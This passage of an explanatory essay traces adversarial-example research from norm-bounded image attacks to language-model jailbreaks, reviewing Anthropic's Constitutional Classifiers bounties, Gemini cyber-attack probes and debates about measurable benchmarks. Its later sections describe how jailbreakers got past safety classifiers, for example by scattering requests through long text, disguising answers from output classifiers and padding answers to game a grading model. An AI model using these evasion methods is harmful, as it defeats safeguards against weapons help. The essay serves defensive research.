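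That loss makes the test set attack easier. The CIFAR-10 leader gets 6.32% of ordinary images wrong, so an attacker who submits random ones needs about 16 tries on average to find a mistake. The most accurate ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison gets 0.5% wrong, so the attacker needs about 200. RobustBench reports accuracy on ordinary images but ranks models by accuracy under norm-bounded attack, so a model can rank first even though it is easier to attack with ordinary images than a classifier ranked below it.

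The benchmark probably reinforced the habit of using norms, but it can't have started that habit, because it dates from October 2020, three years after PGD training and two years after Gilmer and colleagues' critique. Croce and colleagues report that other researchers were soon citing the leaderboards as the state of the art and testing new attacks on the collected models. This is good evidence that people used the benchmark, but there is no comparable evidence of how many would have chosen another problem without it.

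### An easier problem, still unsolved

Researchers also had reason to think a harder problem could wait. *Obfuscated Gradients* had shown in 2018 that most of one conference's new defences failed inside the norm ball. Carlini (2020) then reported in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* that he, Tramèr, Brendel and Mądry had spent two months breaking thirteen more. Akhtar and colleagues note that these thirteen came from leading conferences and that their designers had already tried to allow for attackers who adapt to the defence. A contest over arbitrary images could easily look premature if the field could not reliably tell whether a network resisted changes of 8/255.

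The failures are well documented, but their effect on what people chose to study is an inference. The argument also assumes that solving norm-bounded attacks is a step towards solving unrestricted ones. The evidence for that is poor, because norm-bounded training gave little or no protection against rotation and recolouring. Some attacks outside the norm ball were arguably easier to resist, and researchers could work on rotation without first solving the norm-bounded problem. Engstrom and colleagues' defence kept 81.5% accuracy against the rotation grid on CIFAR-10, which is higher than any score on RobustBench's ℓ∞ track for the same images.

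### What attackers of deployed systems did

Apruzzese and colleagues' study of phishing pages, described earlier, found that real attackers blurred logos and altered company names rather than using small perturbations, so the standard rules needed some other justification. Cropping accounted for 20 of the study's 100 examples and background patterns for 8, according to the counts reproduced in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024). Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. This result is weaker evidence, since a successful evasion may go unnoticed or unreported.

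They also examined a 2021 contest in which teams altered phishing pages to get past detectors that they could only query. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied entirely on their knowledge of phishing. The winners were the last to submit and the third-placed team the first, so the number of queries is a poor guide to how much human time an attack takes. Of 1,549 papers at the four main security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 were about attacks on machine learning or defences against them. None of the 88 counted people's time, and only three gave any cost in money.

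All this supports Gilmer and colleagues' claim that real attackers do not keep to a norm limit, but it gives much less support to the unrestricted attacks in the research literature. A phisher who crops a logo does not need a diffusion model or a gradient through a colourisation network, and most published attacks that make large changes are as far from ordinary criminal practice as PGD is. Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

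Their talk suggests another reason why academics kept to standard datasets. Researchers have difficulty finding a working commercial system they may attack, or building a realistic copy of one, while anyone can use CIFAR-10 and a norm limit. Practitioners seem to have applied little pressure for change. At a research seminar in July 2022, several people from industry said that real attackers simply guess.

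### The case for the norm

The best argument for norm-bounded research is the one that Carlini and colleagues gave in 2019, that a model which fails under tiny changes will fail against a freer attacker too. It can be put as a matter of logic. Let A be the set of images that a norm-bounded attacker may submit, and let B be a larger set that includes all of A. Whatever damage an attacker can do with A, an attacker with B can do too, so

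accuracy against B ≤ accuracy against A

This holds as long as both attackers know the same amount about the model. Croce and colleagues call resistance to small perturbations "necessary but not sufficient". ConvNeXt-V2-large, for example, did fairly well on held-out attacks but failed completely against a small ℓ∞ perturbation.

The inequality requires B to contain A. An attacker who can only rotate an image cannot add a perturbation to it, so neither set of attacks contains the other. For example, the ImageNet network in the bird-or-bicycle warm-up withstood most rotations and shifts but almost no small perturbations.

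The inequality also favours attack papers over defence papers. Carlini writes that researchers study constrained attacks because they are harder, and that anyone who can succeed under the constraint can succeed without it. This reasoning does not carry over to defences, because stopping a constrained attacker is little evidence that a defence would stop a freer one. Unrestricted images were therefore most needed for testing defences, especially those that already resisted small perturbations. Yet most papers on unrestricted examples proposed new attacks, many of them against undefended networks that PGD could already fool.

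A second argument is that a field can correct its mistakes when it can measure them. On RobustBench, a published defence claimed 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and the benchmark's creators noticed that most of the last drop came from the black-box Square Attack, which should not do much better than attacks with full access. They ran Square Attack with 30 random restarts, and the figure fell to 7.4%. They then added an automatic warning for the same pattern in other models. In another correction, a later, more specific attack lowered a model's score from 75.28% under AutoAttack to 73.10%, which puts it second on the current leaderboard. Unrestricted attacks had no shared test of this kind, and claims that their images looked natural went largely unchecked until SCOOTER in 2025. In 2025 and 2026, some researchers made a similar case for narrow, measurable problems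 in language model security.

This is a strong defence of the norm as a research tool, and it does not depend on any scenario involving stop signs. The benefits outside security are mixed, though. Croce and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 models with higher robust accuracy also tended to do better on corrupted images and on pictures from other sources. But ℓ∞ training made models worse at detecting images unlike anything in their training data, which a classifier must do if it is to abstain on an attacker's strange pictures. Models trained against ℓ2 changes detected such images about as well as ordinary models did.

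## How far this work anticipated language model jailbreaks (2022 to 2026)

From the start, most research on attacking language models did not use a norm to limit how much an attacker could change the input. After chat models such as ChatGPT reached the public in late 2022, the best-known attacks on machine learning were text typed into a chat window. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making weapons, and jailbreaks bypass that training. Published examples use invented roles, persuasion, very long prompts, encodings or strings of nonsense characters.

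In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare research on language model jailbreaks with the older work on images. Two of the paper's four authors, Carlini and Tramèr, did much of that older work. AI companies have also published tests of their own defences, which show how some of the old problems appear in language models.

### What carried over from images

According to Rando and colleagues, language model researchers almost always let the attacker submit any input, because any input might produce a harmful answer. Image classification researchers rarely gave the attacker this much freedom.

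Attackers don't need to know machine learning either, as the users who fooled the "Not Hotdog" app had shown. Rando and colleagues say that the best jailbreaks often come from human experts, but the skill is mostly in wording prompts. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, paid outsiders to attack a defended version of Claude, the participants ranged from professors to newcomers.

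Following the gradient is often not the best way to attack a language model, as was also true of image rotations. The search over rotations got stuck at poor local maxima, whereas text consists of separate symbols, so an attacker can't change a word by a small amount in the direction the gradient indicates. Rando and colleagues describe the existing search methods for text as inefficient and close to random, and cite a 2024 study in which people found stronger attacks than programs did. People's advantage may be shrinking, since experts who later broke one of Anthropic's systems used automated tools.

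Training a model on known attacks still leaves it open to others. Sharma and colleagues tried to train harmful behaviour out of a model using attacks that had succeeded against it, but the training did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to computer code. Partly for this reason, they turned to separate classifiers that check the model's inputs and outputs.

Judging whether an attack worked is also harder with language models than with images. Almost anyone can say whether a picture shows a bird, but Rando and colleagues point out that most people can't tell whether instructions for a weapon would work. Researchers therefore often use another language model as the judge. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which such judges were often only slightly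 better than guessing. An attack may also fool the judge along with the model. A defence that filters answers with the same model that later grades it can get a perfect score while missing everything the judge misses.

Finally, a model that refuses every request is safe but useless, like a classifier that always abstains. Language model researchers measure how many harmless requests a defence makes a model refuse, but they have no single test of whether the model is still useful, because people use it for so many things.

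### What was new

An image classifier returns a label, while a language model writes text of any length. This makes a successful attack harder to define, but Schwinn and colleagues note that it also helps the defender. A second program can read the text as the model writes it and stop the answer before the user sees the rest, whereas a label gives the defender almost nothing to inspect.

Language models also follow instructions, and an attacker can exploit this useful ability by telling the model how to treat a request or write the answer. An attacker cannot instruct an ordinary image classifier in this way through a photograph.

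Jailbreaks can run over several turns, with each message preparing for the next. The classifiers in the earlier sections judged each image separately, so an attacker had no conversation to build on.

The last difference is that attackers may modify a language model itself, by retraining it or removing parts of it, if its parameters are public. Rando and colleagues observe that this would have been pointless in image research, since anyone can train a classifier to be inaccurate. The reason for the difference seems to be the attacker's goal. Someone evading a spam filter has to fool the copy that the e-mail provider runs, so damaging a private copy achieves nothing, whereas someone who wants dangerous instructions can get them from a private copy.

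The change also weakened a standard check on whether a defence had been tested properly. An attacker who can change an image without limit should always succeed, so if a defence survived such an attack, the test was probably flawed. Schwinn and colleagues explain that this check fails for language models, because automated attacks often fail even when they have no limits and the model has no special defence. A failed attack is therefore little evidence of how secure the model is.

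### Wrong for this input, or wrong for any input

Rando and colleagues trace much of the difference to what counts as a failure. In Song and colleagues' notation, an attack on a classifier succeeds if the classifier's label differs from the one people give:

f(x) ≠ o(x)

Whether the answer "dog" is wrong depends on what the picture shows, so the rules for adversarial examples had to keep the true label fixed, usually by limiting the norm of the perturbation.

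For a language model, let f(x) be the answer to a prompt x, and let H be the set of harmful answers. A jailbreak succeeds if

f(x) ∈ H

Jailbreaks have no equivalent of the true label o(x). A usable recipe for a weapon is harmful whatever prompt produced it, so the attacker has no meaning to preserve and there is no natural limit on the prompt.

Some researchers conclude that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks. A classifier must label guacamole as "guacamole" but never give a cat that label, whereas a language model could withhold instructions for building explosives in every case. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms. An attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless, so that no single answer is harmful on its own.

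Judging an answer often requires reading the prompt as well. If a user pastes in a dangerous text and asks the model to repeat it, the answer is in the harmful set H, but the user has learned nothing. Rando and colleagues use this example to show that "any input that leads to harmful content" is too broad a definition of an attack. In a milder case from Anthropic's testing in 2025, one participant got past a question partly by supplying pieces of the answer. Other answers look innocent until one reads the prompt that explains their code words. So the distinction holds for the developer's aim, which is that some information should never reach the user, but a program may need the prompt to recognise failure.

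### Rotated pictures and role-play

Some jailbreaks resemble semantic adversarial examples. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives unusual capitalisation as one example. It changes how a request looks, but a person can still read it, much as a person can still recognise an object that has been rotated. Translation into another language is similar.

Role-play and persuasion jailbreaks have no counterpart in the image work. A rotated image fools a classifier because the network fails to recognise what the image shows, whereas a persuasive prompt can work on a model that has processed the request correctly, presumably because it supplies a context in which training has made the model more likely to answer. Making classifiers robust to every rotation and colour change would not have prepared researchers for these jailbreaks.

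Jailbreaks fit better into the class of content-constrained inputs that Gilmer and colleagues described in 2018. A jailbreak has to convey a request, just as spam has to convey its advertisement, but the attacker can change everything else. Researchers can test whether a prompt conveys the request. For one experiment, Sharma and colleagues discarded every prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a model without safety training. This is like running altered malware to see whether it still does harm.

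Disguising a request to get past a defence can also make the model's answer less accurate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) took the disguises from two attacks that hide both the request and the answer, and applied them to a set of hard science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, 49% with the first and 32.3% with the second. An attacker who used the second would often get past the defence and receive a wrong answer. However, the loss of accuracy varied so much between the two that attackers may find disguises that reduce it less.

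Gilmer and colleagues defined content-constrained inputs by what the attacker must keep, and did not specify how the rest of the input would cause an error. Role-play jailbreaks fit this definition only because it covers almost any input.

### A paid test of a defence

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the closest language model counterpart to the defence that the 2018 bird-or-bicycle contest was meant to produce. Like Redwood's injury filter, they screen what another model writes.

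Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. They used a language model without safety training to write example requests and answers for each kind, then automatically translated and reworded these examples and put them into the style of known jailbreaks. They trained two classifiers on the results, one to check the user's prompt and another to check the answer as the model writes it. After each piece of the answer, the second classifier estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful and cuts it off if the estimate is too high.

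The team offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that got detailed answers to all ten of its questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It invited 405 of about 800 applicants, and about 183 of those invited took an active part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

None of the 113 reports that participants submitted answered all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave, though nine answered more than six at that level. When full detail was required, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. A programming error made one report seem to succeed by letting up to 128 more pieces of text through after the classifier flagged a problem.

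A language model graded the answers by counting how many expected points each contained. Participants exploited this by making answers very long or softening a question until it was nearly harmless. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the grading was the weakest part of the system. Some of the reported successes would therefore have been of little use to a criminal.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service. It would not have qualified for the 2018 contest, which let a classifier abstain on at most 20% of ordinary images.

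In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to jailbreak a version of the system for a week, with eight questions on chemical weapons. The system held for five days before four entrants passed all eight levels. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes another entry as borderline, while the remaining two relied on several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic announced prizes only on the third day, so entrants were competing for money during only part of the five days.

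| | Bird or bicycle (2018) | Invited bounty | Public demo (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's view of the defence | Code and parameters | Answers and a description of the system | Answers and grades |
| What breaks the defence | One confident mistake | A method that answers all ten questions | A method that answers all eight questions |
| Judge | Several people, unanimous | Language model with a marking scheme | Language model, with later checks by staff |
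| Duration | 90 days without a mistake | About two months | One week |
| Result | Prize phase apparently never ran | No universal jailbreak | One universal jailbreak |
| Total paid | Nothing known | $95,000 | $55,000 |

Whether the defence held depends mainly on what counts as breaking it. By Anthropic's count, 339 people passed the first question in the public demo and only four passed the eighth. Under the 2018 rule, where a single mistake was enough to break a defence, the system would have failed hundreds of times. Willison (2025), a software developer who follows language models on his weblog, was disappointed by the choice of goal, since a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap.

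Sharma and colleagues justify the goal by the kind of attacker they fear. An untrained person trying to make a weapon needs correct answers at many steps and can't recognise a wrong one. They illustrate this with a process of N steps, assuming a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each, the rate that their most successful participant reached. The chance of getting detailed answers at every step is then

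0.6ᴺ

For ten steps this is about 0.6%. They present it only as an illustration, because it treats the steps as independent and equally hard. In the bounty programme, the easiest question had more than 30 successful reports and the hardest had four. An attacker could also keep trying at the difficult steps. The goal suits long technical processes, but it would be a poor goal where a single answer can do serious harm.

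The public test was harder on the defence than real use in two ways. Participants learned from the grader whether an answer was good enough, which a criminal could find out only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas normally it could investigate users who kept setting them off and retrain the system. Gilmer and colleagues had asked in 2018 whether an attacker faces a fixed defence or one that can respond. But the participants never had the parameters, which the 2018 contest would have given them.

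### Lower refusal costs, and more jailbreaks

Sharma and colleagues built a version of the classifiers that needed less computation. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, it increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Running the classifiers still added 23.7% to the computation.

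They tested this version on 5,681 jailbreak attempts built with methods they had kept out of the training data. It blocked more than 95% of them, while Claude without the classifiers blocked 14%. This is the kind of held-out test Gilmer and colleagues proposed, but the separation was incomplete. The team chose the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in its jailbreak collection, so some information about the test may have reached the system.

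Further paid testing found universal jailbreaks in a system of the older design. Cunningham and colleagues report four that got the system to answer every question in at least half the detail an unprotected model gave. The four took an average of 27 hours' work each. Some attacks scattered a request through a longer text. Others made the model disguise its answer so that the output classifier, which could not see the prompt, did not flag it.

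They therefore replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the prompt and the answer together. To save computation, they later added a first classifier that uses less computation and sent only suspicious conversations to the one that uses more. In the final system, the first classifier is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the language model has already computed while processing the text. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier.

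The table counts a jailbreak as high-risk if it answered more than five of the eight questions in at least half the detail.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073 |
| Joint reading of prompt and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036 |
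| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050 |

Cunningham and colleagues describe the final system as the most robust, but one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts is too little evidence to show this. If each attempt had been as likely to succeed as one against the two-stage system, testers would have found at most one such jailbreak about 48% of the time. Even at the older design's rate, they would have done so about 12% of the time. The tests also used different questions, prizes and protected models.

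The fall in refusals is also smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier 0.38%, but their own rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The reduction in computation is clearer, since the final system needs about a fortieth as much as the single joint classifier.

No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. A bounty that ends without a winner therefore shows that a defence is hard for the participants to break. That is useful, but it falls well short of the 2018 ambition of a model that never makes a confident mistake.

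### Held-out attacks on Gemini's probes

Google DeepMind also uses probes, in this case to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested them on several kinds of attack left out of training. The table gives the percentage of attacks each detector missed. One of the detectors, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is a language model that the researchers prompted to do the same job, without training it on any of these attacks.

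| Attack | In the probes' training? | Simple averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests | Yes | 13.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Several turns | Yes | 63.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Very long prompts | No | 99.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Known jailbreaks | No | 70.5 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| New disguises written by a language model | No | 47.6 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

The simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a harmful sentence in a very long text hardly affects the result. The selected probe scores a prompt by its most suspicious short stretch, and it caught nearly all the long attacks although it was trained only on short ones. It caught a larger share of the known jailbreaks than of the plain short requests, perhaps because jailbreaks have recognizable wording. But it missed more than 40% of the newly written disguised requests. Good results on published attacks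 therefore did not reliably predict good results on unfamiliar ones, as had been true for image classifiers.

Some of these attacks were not strictly unforeseen. Kramár and colleagues designed the new probes to handle long prompts, and they considered the test results when choosing which probe to study further. The newly written disguises are the better test, though they came from a fixed procedure, because a more elaborate search that adjusted each attempt after feedback had done no better in the team's trials.

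A different probe missed only 3.9% of the new disguises, but it flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts and 70% of harmless conversations about security, compared with 1.2% and 11.5% for the selected probe. This trade-off is especially hard in cybersecurity because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

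### Description, prediction and influence

The claim that the 2018 critics anticipated jailbreaks could mean that they described the right attacker, that they predicted these attacks, or that their methods helped later defenders. The evidence differs for each meaning.

Gilmer and colleagues' description of the attacker fits people who write jailbreaks, who choose their own inputs, retry freely and have no reason to keep their changes small. However, they assumed that the attacker succeeds by causing a labelling error. They added that if an attacker had an easier route that didn't need such an error, their framework might be missing something important about the system. Attackers have such a route with chat models, because a model can give a harmful answer without misinterpreting the request.

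Once a developer puts a classifier in front of the model, the attacker has to make that classifier mislabel a text, so the older description fits again. Successful participants in the invited bounty programme had to hide what they were asking for. Well-known jailbreaks that state their harmful purpose openly work on models without classifiers, but they were absent from the successful attacks. Anthropic does, however, list role-play among the most successful strategies in the public demo.

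The case that this work predicted jailbreaks is much weaker. None of the 2018 scenarios involved a model that writes an answer or relied on persuading a model. The closest scenario, a hidden command to a voice assistant, resembles prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that a language model will read while working for someone else. But the 2018 example depended on a person in the room not noticing the command, and being noticed is seldom the obstacle when a model reads a document by itself.

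Citations document some of this work's influence. Rando and colleagues cite the 2018 critique for the point that resistance inside the norm ball is necessary but not sufficient. An earlier workshop version by Rando, Zhang and colleagues, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, also cites the bird-or-bicycle paper and Song and colleagues' generated images. It says that unrestricted attacks had received some study but that the vast majority of research stayed with the norm ball. The corresponding passage of the 2026 version omits that sentence. Schwinn and colleagues cite image attacks that change colours or add weather effects, and compare them with jailbreaks that only reword a request. In both cases, defences that did well in controlled tests failed against simple attacks.

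These citations show that the earlier work shaped how some researchers understand the problem. The evidence that it shaped the defences is weaker. Catherine Olsson, who helped organise the 2018 contest, worked on the synthetic training data for Constitutional Classifiers, and Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of Redwood's study, gave feedback on the paper. But the paper cites neither the 2018 critique nor the contest paper, and testing on examples kept out of training is normal practice throughout machine learning. Cunningham and colleagues do cite the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues, for the observation that attackers usually find ways round defences that once worked. Those guidelines came from the norm-bounded tradition as much as from its critics. It is plausible that people carried ideas from one project to the next, but these papers do not document it.

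### Should researchers go back to narrower problems?

Rando and colleagues think research on attacking and defending language models is in a worse position than image research was. Researchers did not solve the image problem in a decade, even though it had a clear goal, a clear limit on the attacker and an automatic score. Work on language models has a vague goal and no such limit, and companies keep changing the models that researchers attack. In their view, papers that expose a real danger are worth writing even if nobody can define harm exactly. For scientific understanding, they want formal, measurable problems, arguing that a field that can't solve those has little hope of solving vaguer ones.

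Schwinn and colleagues independently reached a similar position and are more specific about remedies. They want public leaderboards, models that anyone can download, and separate tests for separate harms, so that a score doesn't mix dangerous instructions with copyright violations. They also suggest that companies give researchers access to unchanged versions of their models for a guaranteed period.

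The opposing view, as Rando and colleagues describe it, is that the field has finally begun to study the real problem. Everyone knew that the norm ball was a stand-in, and researchers could have invented a similar limit for text, such as allowing the attacker to change only a few words. They chose instead to study attackers as they are, which may make measurable progress slower. Schwinn and colleagues raise a related objection to their own proposal, that success on a simplified task can create false confidence. People discovered by hand that rewording a request could defeat leading models, a weakness that automated attacks had missed.

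Others say that defences are already improving, since newer models are harder to break. Rando and colleagues answer that the average attack may fail more often while a determined attacker still succeeds. They also worry about layered defences whose designers keep the details private, because outsiders can't test them properly. This applies to Constitutional Classifiers, for which Sharma and colleagues withheld some details for security. (Rando and Carlini had both joined Anthropic by the time of the 2026 version.)

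Image research supports part of each side's case. Using a norm to limit how much an attacker could change an image let researchers catch false claims of robustness, but robustness within that limit carried over poorly to rotation and recolouring. Language model defences tested only against attackers who may change a limited number of words could fail in the same way. Whether it helps to narrow the problem therefore depends largely on which part researchers narrow.

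Some of the proposals test for a narrower kind of harm without restricting the attacker. Schwinn and colleagues suggest testing whether an attacker can make a model use slurs, which a program can detect much more easily than harm in general. They also suggest training a model not to reveal a secret key unless it receives a particular hidden input. Any text that extracts the key counts as a success, so a program can score the attack without a human judge. A program could not score the bird-or-bicycle contest this way because the wrong answer depended on the image, whereas the secret key is the same for every input.

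A test like this allows both unrestricted attacks and automatic scoring, whereas image researchers had to choose between them. Its weakness is that a key is a single string, while an attacker can collect dangerous knowledge in pieces and in many wordings. Anthropic's contests were a compromise that left attackers unrestricted but used a fixed list of questions and a marking scheme. Participants still earned credit by exploiting that scheme.
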